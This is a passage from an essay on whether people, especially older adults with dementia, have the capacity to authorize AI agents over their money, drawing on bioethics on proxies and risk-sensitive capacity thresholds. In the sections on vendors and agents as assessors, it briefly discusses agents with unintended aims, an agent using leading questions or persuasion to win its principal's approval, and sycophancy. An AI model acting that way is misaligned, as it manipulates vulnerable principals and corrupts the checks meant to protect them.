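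People may also be reluctant to get to know an agent while they are well. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025, *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*) showed storyboards of agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs consisting of an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. The healthy participants wanted an agent that would already know them well if their memory declined. But they resisted adopting one beforehand because they worried that relying on it would make dementia more likely. If they wait until their memory declines, they will have to judge an unfamiliar agent when they are less able to do so.

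An agent also doesn't share its principal's life as a relative might. If it loses her savings, it doesn't lose an inheritance or damage a family relationship. Sim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people see AI's apparent lack of self-interest as an advantage when they might lose something. This is only half right, because although an agent won't want her house for itself, its vendor may want her fees, and training may have given the agent aims that neither she nor the vendor intended. One of Sim and colleagues' participants said that his trust would depend on "who's running the bot, who owns the bot".

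A track record can partly substitute for the personal acquaintance people have with a human proxy. Suppose an agent has managed a woman's savings for 24 months without a serious mistake. Even if the risk were the same and independent each month, an agent with a 12% monthly chance of a serious mistake would have about a 5% chance of such a clean record (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05), so she can't comfortably rule out a monthly failure rate slightly below 12%. If markets rose throughout those two years, she also learns little from the record about what the agent would do in a crash. Her son may never have managed money in a crash either, but she has seen him in other crises, and people's character is somewhat consistent across situations. It is much less clear that an agent that handles electricity bills well would also handle falling markets well.

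Kim recommends a "concurrent" proxy for research, who learns the patient's values by making decisions jointly with her early in the disease. An agent could start similarly, by proposing decisions for a year while its principal makes them. The principal would also learn about the agent, especially if she chose some difficult cases for it.

Published evaluations can cover far more situations than any one user will see. But like a stranger's references, they only describe how the product did elsewhere, in tests and perhaps in an earlier version. Someone also has to interpret them, and a person who can't compare two investment funds may be no better at comparing two sets of test results.

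Still, people entrust money to banks and solicitors they barely know, relying on licenses, insurance and regulators. Similar safeguards for an agent could give trust-based consent the basis it needs. A principal might then only have to understand that someone independent has checked the agent and that someone would have to repay her if it broke its limits. This would help with theft or an unauthorized payment, but less with a poor investment that the agent was permitted to make, which banks don't normally refund.

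Executives already appoint strangers when they hire people after a few interviews and a trial period. But they know what an ordinary employee is likely to get wrong, which makes a new employee easier to supervise than an unfamiliar agent. An agent that an official appoints to decide benefit claims is more like a court-appointed guardian, who, as Kim notes, may have no link to the person's values or history.

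### People who trained an AI proxy

Sim and colleagues tried out an AI proxy in Singapore with 15 people aged 40 or over, recruited for their personal or family experience of serious illness. They asked the participants to train it to decide whether doctors should attempt resuscitation. Six of the 15 could not name a person they trusted to be their proxy, so their alternative to an AI proxy might be a stranger.

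In four workshops, participants told the agent what mattered in their daily lives, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept in return for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live. In each, they made their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the "training" consisted of adding participants' latest answers and feedback to its next prompt.

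Participants said they agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (86.7%). But in nine of those cases they had originally chosen the opposite, so the agent matched their prior choice only 56 times (74.7%). A fixed rule of recommending resuscitation only in the two of the five scenarios with the better prognoses would have matched almost as many, 53 of the 75. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the agent had learned what distinguished each participant from the others.

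The nine changes of mind may have happened because the agent's reasons helped people work out what they wanted. One participant suggested this when she said that it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". But people may instead have deferred to a fluent explanation. That would be a serious problem for a proxy, because someone who adopts the proxy's view can no longer tell whether it represents her own.

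Participants disagreed about how much authority such an agent should have. One preferred the agent to relatives who "want you to live no matter what". Another recalled panicking in his mother's last hours and telling the doctor something that contradicted her wish for a quiet death. Others wanted a doctor or family member to keep the final say. One woman said she trusted the agent because she had trained it, but still wanted a human witness. Her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it, and a track record would have to show all three.

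The study didn't assess anyone's capacity to appoint the agent, and it didn't compare the agent with a relative making the same predictions. Its participants were mostly well educated, and the model is now old. Resuscitation is a single yes-or-no decision, whereas people might give an agent much broader authority over their money.

### When appointing takes more capacity than deciding

Appointing a relative has the advantage of requiring few instructions. Coleman, a lawyer at the Spectrum Institute, points out that a person may know whom she wants to make her choices even if she can't tell a proxy what to decide in various circumstances. Appel reports that Kim and Appelbaum likewise think writing instructions for future research takes more capacity than naming a research proxy.

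People who authorize an AI agent usually have to choose the agent and also decide what it should achieve, which accounts it should use and when it should check with them. A daughter whose mother tells her to "look after my money" can fill the gaps with what she knows about her mother and about how daughters normally behave. An agent given the same instruction may fill them in ways the mother would never have thought to forbid.

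A broader mandate also requires the person to understand more. To pay a $90 electricity bill, she needs to know that she owes the money and that the company may cut off her power if she doesn't pay. To let an AI agent pay all her bills, she also needs to know that it might pay a fake one or renew a subscription she no longer wants, and that she may not notice for months. She could therefore have the capacity to pay every bill herself but lack the capacity to appoint the agent. A general power of attorney for her son is just as broad, but she has a much better idea of how a son might misuse it.

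This argument is strong for a broad, lasting authorization and much weaker for a narrow one. An enduring power may contain conditions or restrictions (*J, Re (Enduring Power of Attorney)*, The National Archives), and so can an agent's mandate.

It also matters whether the principal can change her mind. Appel finds the case for a low bar especially compelling if a patient can revoke the appointment at any time and her disagreement overrides the proxy. Albany Law School describes "act now" legislation, under which a healthcare proxy could act before a doctor formally determines that the patient has lost capacity. If the patient and proxy disagreed, the patient's decision would prevail, and she could dismiss the proxy. The same rule would suit most AI agents, since they usually act while their principals still have capacity. But it protects a person with dementia less as she loses the ability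 to notice what the agent is doing, which is when she most needs a proxy.

Appel would also vary the scrutiny, applying the least when a patient names the person who would have decided anyway and the most when she replaces an earlier proxy for no apparent reason. Under this scheme, replacing a son who has been her proxy for ten years with an AI agent would deserve closer scrutiny than naming an agent when she has never appointed anyone. Whether a riskier appointment should also require the patient to have more ability is part of the dispute over whether capacity thresholds should rise with risk.

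### A retiree who can't compare investments

Suppose a 79-year-old woman in England has early Alzheimer's disease and £180,000 in savings. An adviser has explained the difference between a share fund and a bond fund on three different days, using simple words and a diagram. Each time, she lost track before she could choose. She probably lacks the capacity to choose between the funds, but she wants her bank's AI agent to manage the money.

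She tells the assessor that the agent is a computer program, that it can move her savings between the bank's funds but can't send them anywhere else, and that it might lose some of them. Her son will see the statement every month, and she can phone the bank to have the agent switched off. When the assessor asks why she doesn't want her son to manage the money, she says he is hopeless with it and they would quarrel. When the assessor asks what would happen if the savings fell by a third, she says she would have about £120,000 left and her pension covers the rent.

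She has the capacity to appoint this agent, even though she still can't compare the funds. Under *Re K*, her inability to manage the savings herself doesn't disqualify her. She understands what she is handing over, accepts that she could lose money, and has her own reason for choosing the agent. The limits on the agent make capacity easier to establish because they leave her with fewer consequences to understand.

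Now suppose the agent would control all her accounts, and that for the past year it has greeted her by name every morning and asked about her garden. "He's a lovely boy," she says. "He'd never let me down." The assessor explains that it is a program and could lose her money or send it to the wrong person. She agrees, but ten minutes later she says it would never do that, because it knows how hard she worked for her savings. The next day the assessor explains it differently, with her son present, and the result is the same.

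If she said this about her son, it might be a good reason, since she has known him for fifty years. But she is applying what she knows about people to a program, and her illness apparently prevents her from keeping the correction in mind. She probably lacks the capacity to appoint this agent.

She may still be able to grant her son a power of attorney if she understands what it would let him do. She may also be able to decide for herself to leave the £180,000 in an ordinary savings account, because that decision mainly requires her to understand that the money will be fairly safe there and won't grow much.

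## Whether the required capacity should rise with the stakes

The retiree with £180,000 could lose much of what she has if her bank's agent failed badly, while a woman whose agent only sorts her email might lose an afternoon. Many people would want to be surer of the retiree's capacity before accepting her choice, and some would also require her to have a greater capacity. Bioethicists have argued about both ideas since 1984.

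### The sliding scale

*The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990) describes the sliding scale that Drane proposed for patients. If a treatment is safe and clearly beneficial, the patient only has to be aware of her situation and agree. If the diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is somewhat dangerous or there are real alternatives, she must understand the risks and outcomes of the options and decide on that basis. If her decision looks irrational and life-threatening to both doctors and the public, she must also give reasons that relate the medical facts to her own values. Other people don't have to accept her reasons, but the reasons can't be "purely private or idiosyncratic".

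Buchanan and Brock's 1989 version compares the patient's choice with her other options. She needs only minimal ability if her choice seems likely to go much better for her than the alternatives, but a high level of ability if it seems likely to go much worse. English judges have said similar things, as in the case *Re T*, which Berens and Kim (2022) quote in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

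The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the main argument for requiring more capacity when the stakes are higher. Society assesses capacity, instead of honoring every choice a person can express, because it wants to protect people who decide badly as well as respect freedom. It therefore makes sense to protect them more when they have more to lose.

Fogal and Schwan (2023) argue in *Ditching decision-making capacity* that a fixed threshold fails wherever it is set. A threshold low enough to let people with impairments make small decisions won't protect them when they make dangerous ones, and one high enough to protect them would also stop them from making the small ones.

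### The cost of each mistake

An assessor can wrongly accept a person's choice or wrongly override it. Douglas (2022) argues in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements* that a capacity test should reflect how often each mistake will happen and how bad it would be.

This idea can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the person is able to make the decision, *F* the cost of wrongly accepting her choice, and *D* the cost of wrongly overriding it. Accepting her choice has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and overriding it has an expected cost of *p* × *D*. Accepting is at least as good when (1 − *p*) × *F* is no more than *p* × *D*, which means treating her as capable when

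*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *D*).

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that wrongly overriding someone always costs 4.

| What the agent does | *F* | *D* | Required *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts email | 1 | 4 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Manages a pension | 16 | 4 | 16/20 = 0.8 |

If an assessor thinks a woman is as likely to have the capacity for each decision as to lack it, the assessor should let her give an AI agent control of her email but not her pension.

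*F* measures how much worse things go than if someone else had made the decision, not simply the amount of money at risk. If the woman's son would pick the same agent and give it the same powers, overriding her gains nothing, however large the pension.

The formula justifies overriding an ordinary adult only when *F* is much larger than *D*. In the medical figures that Schwan cites, 2.8% of healthy elderly people lacked capacity. If the same share lacked capacity to authorize an agent, *p* would start at 0.972, and *F* would have to exceed about 139, nearly 35 times *D*, before an assessor had reason to override a healthy person she knew nothing else about.

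It is much harder on people whose ability is in doubt. If 100 people each have a 75% chance of being able to hand over their pensions, all of them fall short of 0.8, so about 75 capable people would be denied the decision in order to protect the others. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, rejects this kind of reasoning from how bad each error would be. He holds that respecting a person's autonomous choice takes priority over serving her interests, whereas in the formula a large enough *F* always outweighs *D*.

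An English assessor couldn't use the formula as it stands, because the Mental Capacity Act fixes the standard of proof at the balance of probabilities. She would have to accept the choices of all 100 people, but she can investigate more thoroughly before deciding whether someone has capacity.

### More ability or more evidence

The formula concerns how sure the assessor is, whereas Drane's scale concerns how much the person can do. Berens and Kim treat this difference as the main division in the literature. Of the 41 publications they reviewed, 22 supported requiring more ability for riskier decisions, 12 supported requiring only more evidence of ability, and 7 supported neither.

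An assessor could require more ability of someone handing over a pension by expecting her to explain why her plan suits her better than the alternatives, when a rough grasp of the plan would be enough for a smaller sum. The assessor could instead require more evidence by keeping the same standard but interviewing her twice, on different days and with new examples.

Douglas separates the "true standard" of competence, the level of ability that makes a decision autonomous, from the "test", the level a person must show before others treat her decision as autonomous. People can choose only the test, which they need because abilities are hard to measure and philosophers disagree about how much ability autonomy requires. Douglas's argument supports a stricter test for riskier decisions, even if the true standard never changes.

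An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why it is harder to defend raising the standard itself. A cooking student makes a perfect omelet nine times out of ten. If her place at chef school depends on the next one, her odds are still nine in ten. Requiring better odds may be sensible as a form of protection, but it doesn't reflect any change in her ability.

The other example, from Wilks, is a moderately reliable acrobat who seems competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Critics reply that the net makes him safer, not more competent. Pugh adds that walking a tightrope competently includes not getting hurt, whereas people can make a decision autonomously and still come to harm.

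The two versions lead an assessor to do different things, though some writers doubt that they differ in practice, since someone who just misses a raised threshold loses the right to decide either way. An assessor who lacks evidence can gather more, and the person may pass next week, but another interview won't help if the assessor thinks the decision demands more ability than the person has.

### Whether risk belongs in the test

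A standard that rises with risk can be abused. Wicclair, whom Berens and Kim quote, warns that people who favor paternalism may set it "arbitrarily and unattainably high" whenever they think a choice is dangerous. They could then call any choice they disliked incompetent, which would make the promise to respect every competent choice meaningless. Brock replies that this would be true only if assessors had no other criteria for incompetence, and they do. His reply is less reassuring because most supporters of the sliding scale don't say what the higher standard consists of. The formula doesn't specify it either, since the assessor still has to choose *F* and *D*.

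Wicclair also suspects that people confuse risk with complexity, because risky decisions are often complicated too. Mellgard and Gligorov, in *Complexity, not Severity*, would adjust the threshold only for the cognitive complexity of the decision. This works well for many AI agents, because a broad mandate comes with more facts to understand. But it would set a higher threshold for authorizing forty rules for filing email than for "sell my house to the highest bidder", even though the house sale matters far more. An assessor should spend at least as long on the house sale as on the email rules.

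Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker (2022), in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense*, entirely reject a higher standard for riskier choices. According to Douglas, they argue that nobody has explained why a riskier choice should need more capacity, and that difficulty can't explain it because some choices between dangerous options are easy and some between safe options are hard. Douglas thinks they may be right about the true standard. Even so, the test for capacity could still be stricter for riskier choices, and Berens and Kim found no critic who objected to requiring more evidence.

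Culver and Gert object that the sliding scale makes competence depend on something outside the person. They imagine two doctors who examine a patient with puzzling symptoms. She understands everything they tell her but refuses further tests because she isn't in pain and would rather wait. The doctors agree about her mind and disagree only about her illness. One thinks waiting is safe, so on Drane's scale he must call her competent. The other thinks it is dangerous and finds her reasons inadequate, so he must call her incompetent.

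This could happen often with AI agents, since experts disagree so much about their risks. Two engineers might hear a shop owner give the same answers about the same purchasing agent and reach opposite conclusions about her capacity because only one trusts the agent's latest update.

Culver and Gert would judge separately whether a person is competent and whether the person's choice is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that they consider a patient incompetent if he refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of fear, but in the 1990 paper they say that such a patient is competent and that doctors should overrule him anyway. They would allow this only when a refusal is seriously irrational, meaning that it will lead to death or serious permanent injury without benefiting anyone.

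Hardly any authorization of an AI agent is irrational in that sense. Even the executive whose colleagues think she is reckless expects to save time or money. So if she is competent, on Culver and Gert's view nobody has a paternalistic reason to stop her, though her firm can still stop her to protect itself.

### Replacing the yes-or-no finding

Fogal and Schwan want to stop using the concept of capacity to decide who gets to choose. They compare two patients, Hansel and Gretel, who both have a history of paranoia and mania. Each has an infected toe and refuses amputation, partly out of suspicion. The two patients understand, appreciate and reason equally well. Without the operation, another infection would almost certainly kill Hansel, who has other illnesses, but doctors could treat one in Gretel.

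Fogal and Schwan think doctors should overrule Hansel's refusal and accept Gretel's. The sliding scale gives the same result, because under it Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. But his refusal is just as autonomous as hers, so the finding that he lacks capacity hides the fact that the doctors are overriding a partly autonomous choice in order to save his life. The finding also can't justify their decision, because they had to weigh his life against his autonomy to reach it.

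They would prefer doctors to measure autonomy as a matter of degree, without considering risk, and then weigh the result openly against the patient's welfare and values. Above some level of autonomy, which most adults would reach, doctors would defer to the patient whatever the stakes.

This is more honest than the sliding scale, but somebody still has to decide whether to amputate the toe. Openness might also lead doctors to overrule people more readily, because they would no longer need a finding of incapacity.

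The proposal suits AI agents better than amputations, because a customer can give an agent partial authority. A bank can let an agent manage a quarter of her savings, whereas a surgeon can't partly amputate a toe to reflect a patient's partial autonomy. If capacity were measured in degrees, the amount the agent manages could depend on the customer's ability, and she would keep some say in cases where a yes-or-no finding would leave her with none.

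### Capable of accepting but not of refusing

Pugh illustrates a strange consequence of the sliding scale with the example of Joe, who needs a safe, simple operation that could save his life. Joe might have the capacity to accept the operation but not to refuse it, because refusing is much riskier. Yet the same facts matter to both decisions, and Culver and Gert point out that one purpose of finding a patient competent is to let him decide either way.

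Supporters of the scale disagree on how to reply. Brock treats accepting and refusing as separate decisions that involve different reasoning. Den Hartogh, whom Berens and Kim also quote, allows a refusal to prompt an assessment but applies the result to both answers. Den Hartogh's reply seems better, because if Joe can't understand what the operation is for, his consent carries no more weight than his refusal.

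Douglas explains why doctors can usually accept a patient's "yes" without closely checking his capacity. They have a duty to offer only treatments they believe are in the patient's interests, and their judgment is fairly reliable. A patient who agrees without having capacity will therefore probably still get a beneficial treatment, whereas a patient who refuses without having capacity will probably miss out on one.

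With AI agents the asymmetry usually reverses. A vendor sells the same agent to anyone who pays, without having to believe that it is in that customer's interests. A woman who declines it keeps managing her own pension and can change her mind later. If she accepts without being able to judge the decision, she may lose control of the money before anyone notices. Accepting therefore has the larger *F* and needs closer scrutiny, so an AI company should not copy the medical habit of questioning refusals but not acceptances.

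Refusing an agent is sometimes riskier than authorizing it. If a man with dementia has stopped opening his bills and declines an agent that would pay them, he could lose his heating in January. Refusal can also become riskier over time. If an agent has run a firm's purchasing for three years and the human buyers have left, switching it off might stop deliveries within a week.

Even so, withdrawing an authorization should normally require very little capacity. A private user who says "stop" is taking back control of her own affairs, and if she was confused, she can usually restart the agent.

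### How assessors treat risk

Fogal and Schwan cite a 2006 experiment in which Kim and others showed clinicians videos of capacity interviews. The experienced clinicians were "clearly influenced" by the risks and benefits of the patient's decision. Professional guidance in the United States, including a handbook from the American Bar Association and the American Psychological Association, often supports taking those risks and benefits into account.

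Hospital psychiatrists describe doing the same thing in *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study across three jurisdictions. Several spoke of "setting the bar" or shifting the threshold as the risk rose. In one case, an assessor had found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A psychiatrist found that she had capacity after a speech and language therapist explained that certain foods carried less risk of choking than the staff had thought. Other support may also have helped her, but the case is close to Culver and Gert's example of the two doctors.

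Some assessors consider risk at an earlier stage. In *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world*, a qualitative study of practice under the English Act, some participants thought it right to question a person's capacity when a decision was risky. This affects who gets assessed but doesn't change the standard they must meet.

The effects of risk and complexity are hard to separate in figures on actual judgments. Psychiatrists judged far fewer people with Alzheimer's disease capable of consenting to the neurosurgical trial than to the drug trial, but the neurosurgical trial was probably also harder to understand.

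All this is evidence of what assessors do, and they could be wrong to do it. If assessors of AI agents also adjust to the risk they perceive, their findings will be only as good as their beliefs about the agent. The woman with anorexia had a therapist who could correct the staff, but an AI agent's assessors may have no one to correct them.

### Stakes that are unknown or add up

An assessor needs a value for *F* to use the formula. A doctor can usually estimate what will happen if a patient refuses an operation, but a person may have to authorize an agent before anyone knows what it will be able to damage.

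The assessor could use an average value of *F*. Suppose wrongly accepting the authorization would probably do 1 unit of harm but might do 50, and *D* is still 4. If the chance of the serious outcome is 1%, the average *F* is 1.49 and the required *p* is about 0.27. If the chance is 10%, the average is 5.9 and the required *p* is about 0.6. For a new agent, nobody may know which figure is right, so the same woman could pass or fail because of a guess about the software.

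Assuming the worst doesn't solve this, because the required *p* rises with *F*, and as *F* grows without limit, nobody passes. With *F* at 396, the required *p* is already 0.99, and few people could prove their ability to that standard.

Risks also add up across decisions, as they did for the owner whose agent might delete her files. If each decision carries a 1% chance of an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss over 100 independent decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

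The threshold rises a great deal when one authorization covers many decisions. Suppose a loss of 25 can happen only once, like losing a house. For a single decision, the average *F* is 0.25 and the required *p* is about 0.06. Over 100 decisions, the average *F* is about 15.8 and the required *p* is about 0.8, roughly the same as for the pension. An assessor who looked at each decision separately would approve nearly everyone all 100 times, so she has to set the threshold for the authorization as a whole.

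Failures are often not independent. If 1% of agents have a fault that ruins the first task and the rest never fail, the chance of a loss over 100 decisions is still 1%. The 63% figure, which assumes independence, could therefore be too high for one household. But a fault like that may hit every customer who installed the same update, so a bank with a million customers has a greater risk of many losses at once.

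A higher threshold is the wrong way to protect other people, such as the official's benefit claimants, from losses. Adding the claimants' losses to *F* requires the official to give stronger proof of her ability, but once she has proved it beyond doubt, *p* is 1 and she passes however large *F* is. She can then authorize an agent that harms thousands of people. Preventing that requires a rule about what officials may delegate.

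### Limits on the agent instead of a higher threshold

Wilks's acrobat can be given a net. Similarly, someone who might not be able to judge an unlimited authorization can have a limited one, with a lower *F*. Turning the formula around gives the largest *F* that a person's choice can carry:

*F* ≤ *D* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With *D* at 4 and *p* at 0.5, the answer is 4. If the cost of a mistake rises in proportion to the money involved, the woman who couldn't hand over her whole pension could hand over a quarter of it. She might be able to hand over a little more, because losing the first quarter of a pension usually does less harm than losing the last.

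A limit works better than a higher threshold in several ways. It caps *F* when nobody can estimate the risk, so the two engineers no longer need to agree about the update. It protects capable people from ordinary mistakes, which a threshold doesn't do for anyone who passes it. It can also protect third parties, for example by stopping an agent from refusing a benefit claim without a human decision.

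The limit has to cover the total, however, because an agent that can spend no more than £50 at a time can still spend £5,000 in 100 payments. The software also has to enforce the limit, which it didn't do with Yue's instruction to her agent. Some harms are hard to cap. A spending limit won't stop an agent from sending a woman's medical records to her employer, which takes only one message.

Limits also can't completely replace ability. With *F* at 0.1, the required *p* is about 0.02, so an assessor would accept the choice of someone who almost certainly couldn't make it. Wicclair raises a similar worry about patients who agree with their doctors, since they might count as capable under a very low standard regardless of their mental state. Such cases may cause little harm, but it is misleading to say that the person authorized anything. She should at least know that she is letting something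 act for her and that she could say no, which is roughly what Drane requires for the safest treatments.

If the principal can remove a limit, the assessor can treat her request to do so as a signal to look more closely. Suppose the woman's agent has managed a quarter of her pension for two years and she now wants it to manage the rest. That is a new decision with a much larger *F*, so her capacity to make the first decision doesn't establish that she can make this one.

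## Who should judge a principal's capacity

If a woman wants her agent to manage the rest of her pension, someone has to judge whether she is able to make that decision. In medicine, doctors normally make this judgment, and they often disagree.

### How far human assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In Kim and colleagues' study of people with Alzheimer's disease, five psychiatrists judged 555 videotaped interviews. Kappa for the group was 0.40 to 0.45, depending on the decision, and kappa for pairs of psychiatrists ranged from 0.17 to 0.64. Some were stricter than others, and individual psychiatrists weren't fully consistent in their own judgments. They may also have disagreed because psychiatrists seldom assess whether someone can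 consent to research. Hardly anyone has assessed whether someone can authorize an AI agent, so the first people to try may agree even less.

Sorrentino, in *Performing capacity evaluations*, describes a study in which five physicians watched a videotaped assessment and agreed no more often than chance. Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, had five specialists, including a psychiatrist, a geriatrician and an anesthetist, interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia. The specialists' ratings varied greatly. Some of that variation may be legitimate, because each specialist asked about a decision from their own field, and a patient can be better at one decision than another.

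Structured interviews seem to help assessors agree. In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric inpatients*, two interviewers used the MacCAT-T with the same patients up to a week apart and agreed with a kappa of 0.82. But two assessors who share a misconception about AI agents may agree perfectly and both be wrong.

Howe (2009) argues that no test can make the judgment purely clinical. The assessor has to decide what the patient can do and what she *should* be able to do, and the second question depends on the assessor's values. In a survey of physicians, about a quarter didn't recognize that their values affect their capacity judgments. Howe recommends that assessors ask themselves beforehand which result they hope for. An assessor who gets that result should consider a second opinion from a colleague with different values. When the decision is whether to authorize an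 AI agent, an assessor who thinks agents are dangerous could ask a colleague who uses one every day, and vice versa.

### Who gets questioned

Doctors often question a patient's capacity when the patient refuses something. *Psychiatric Evaluation of Mental Capacity in the General Hospital* (2009) examined 97 requests for capacity assessments at a New York hospital, of which 62 (64%) concerned patients who were refusing treatment or threatening to leave. The average in five other reports was 44%. In 37% of the New York cases, the problem didn't require a capacity assessment. One woman with AIDS, who had refused a blood test, told the psychiatrist that she would be more cooperative if people addressed her more politely.

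The choice of whose capacity to question can also be unfair. *Racial Disparities in Psychiatric Decisional Capacity Consultations* (2022) reviewed 181 consultations at one medical center. Black patients accounted for 43% of the consultations but 18% of admissions. Findings of incapacity did not differ by race, so the disparity arose when doctors decided whose capacity to question. If assessors could choose which principals to check, they might well single out people who are old or write badly.

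A vendor usually earns more when its customers say yes and give the agent more to do, so it has a reason to find them capable or never to assess their capacity. By contrast, a doctor who wants to treat a patient has a reason to question a refusal.

The New York study hints at how such a motive might work. The referring doctors thought that 24 of the patients had capacity, but the psychiatrists agreed about only 9 of them. About half of the other 15 were threatening to leave. The study cites an earlier suggestion that doctors may wish, perhaps unconsciously, for a troublesome patient to have capacity so that he can go. The numbers are too small to establish this, but if doctors do have this bias, a company that stands to make a sale could presumably have a similar one.

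### The vendor

The vendor can reach more people than any other assessor because every customer goes through its setup screens. AI companies already run some checks on their users.

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether a user is under 18. It uses signals such as the general topics she discusses, the times of day she uses ChatGPT and the age of her account. If the system predicts that she may be under 18, it moves her account to a version with extra safeguards. An adult can reverse this by giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

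Age is much easier to check than capacity because a passport can prove someone's age. No document can show that a woman understands what an agent might do with her savings. Unlike age, capacity also depends on the decision being made.

Still, parts of the design are worth copying. An adult who is wrongly predicted to be a teenager keeps her account and can correct the mistake. OpenAI also shows no ads in accounts it moves to the teen version, so it presumably loses some revenue. A vendor will therefore sometimes run a check that costs it money, although public concern about teenagers is probably a large part of the reason.

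OpenAI also looks for distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers signs of psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Because such cases are rare, the company says it has to tolerate false alarms to detect a useful share of them.

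Those false alarms could easily outnumber the real cases. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of people with such signs and 99% of people without them (both rates are invented). If 700 out of a million users have the signs, it flags 693 of them, along with 9,993 of the other 999,300. About 94% of its flags would then be false alarms. That may be tolerable when a flag leads to a gentler reply and a helpline number, but it would be a bad basis for deciding who may use an agent.

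Even a correct flag wouldn't prove incapacity, and a calm, healthy customer who mistakenly thinks the undo button works on payments would raise no flag. Emotional reliance is closest to what a capacity assessor looks for, because it might pick up someone like the retiree who called her agent "a lovely boy". But a person can be fond of an agent and still cap its spending.

OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when rating whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This agreement rate does not measure how well anyone can identify users who lack capacity.

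Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* also focuses on suicide and self-harm, and on the company's requirement that users be at least 18. None of these checks requires a user to explain what an agent could do with her accounts.

If a vendor quizzed its customers at setup, it would write the questions, set the pass mark and lose business whenever somebody failed. Suppose a million people apply, each willing to pay $20 a month, and 97% would pass an easy quiz but only 80% a harder one. By choosing the harder quiz, the vendor would lose 170,000 customers, worth $3.4 million a month. Few product managers would choose it. An outside body should therefore write the questions, set the pass mark and see the results, even if the vendor runs the quiz.

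### The AI agent

An agent that has worked with its principal for two years could notice evidence that a doctor would miss in a half-hour interview. For example, she may forget the agent's spending limit in the evenings but not in the mornings, or she may have started to pay the same bill twice. The agent is also there when she makes the decision, which may be at 11 p.m. with nobody else around.

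AI companies have already built some of the technology. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user has said, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

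Agents could probably keep similar notes about confusion, but a mistaken note could count against a user for months, so she should be able to read and correct it. A user who knows that her agent is recording signs of confusion may also stop asking it questions, even when she is unsure what it can do and ought to ask.

A more serious problem is that the agent can shape the answers it scores. All assessors do this to some extent, and Kontos, Querques and Freudenreich (2015), in *Capable of More*, think they should, to bring out the patient's best performance. But they warn that an assessor can put words in a patient's mouth. They also cite research in which adding a small amount of irrelevant information to a consent discussion left half of a group of previously capable patients with psychotic disorders unable to decide.

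Whoever controls the explanation can therefore influence whether the person is found to have capacity or to lack it. A human doctor can do this too, but an agent that assesses its own principal would explain the authorization, choose the questions, score the answers and then receive the powers.

An AI agent might also be very persuasive. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate money. The donation result is more relevant here because people acted on what they heard and gave away their own money.

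The experiments show what AI can do when persuasion is the goal, so they don't show that an agent would sway a user while assessing her. But even a leading question could spoil the assessment, such as "You know I'd check with you before spending a lot, don't you?" If the user says yes, the agent may record that she understands its spending limits without having tested whether she does. Training that rewards an agent for getting approval could be enough to make it ask such questions, even if it has no hidden plan.

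Sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as the tendency of some AI models to tell users what they want to hear, would cause a similar error, because most people would like to hear that they are capable. There is also a limit on what an agent should try to judge. The English diagnostic threshold might require it to diagnose a medical condition, and Anthropic states that its model Claude is not intended to do that.

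A separate AI assessor from another company would avoid the worst of these conflicts. It could ask everyone the same neutral questions and keep a transcript, which a person could check for leading questions. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this on people who authorize agents. A trial could give the AI and a panel of human assessors the same recorded interviews and compare their judgments. Even if the AI agreed with the panel as well as its members agreed with one another, its mistakes might do more damage, because a single model used for a million people may repeat the same mistake in every interview, while a hundred doctors will make somewhat different ones.

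For now, an agent is more useful for reporting signs of confusion than for judging capacity. It could tell someone that its principal has asked four times this week where her money is, and let that person decide whether it means anything. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a partial model, a feature for people in distress. It lets a user name another adult, who has to accept an invitation explaining the role. A principal could similarly choose, while she is well, who should hear about signs of confusion.

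### Someone with nothing to gain

England and Wales already require an independent check when someone makes a lasting power of attorney, the successor to the enduring power. A "certificate provider" must sign the document to certify that, in their opinion, the donor understands the purpose of the power and the authority it gives, nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to get it, and nothing else prevents the donor from making it.

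The certificate provider doesn't have to be a doctor. A friend who has known the donor personally for at least two years can do it, and so can someone with relevant professional skills, such as a solicitor. The rules disqualify people who are likely to have an interest in the result:

- the attorney, and anyone who is an attorney under another such power from the same donor
- relatives of the donor or of the attorney
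- business partners and employees of either
- the owners and staff of a care home where the donor lives, and their relatives.

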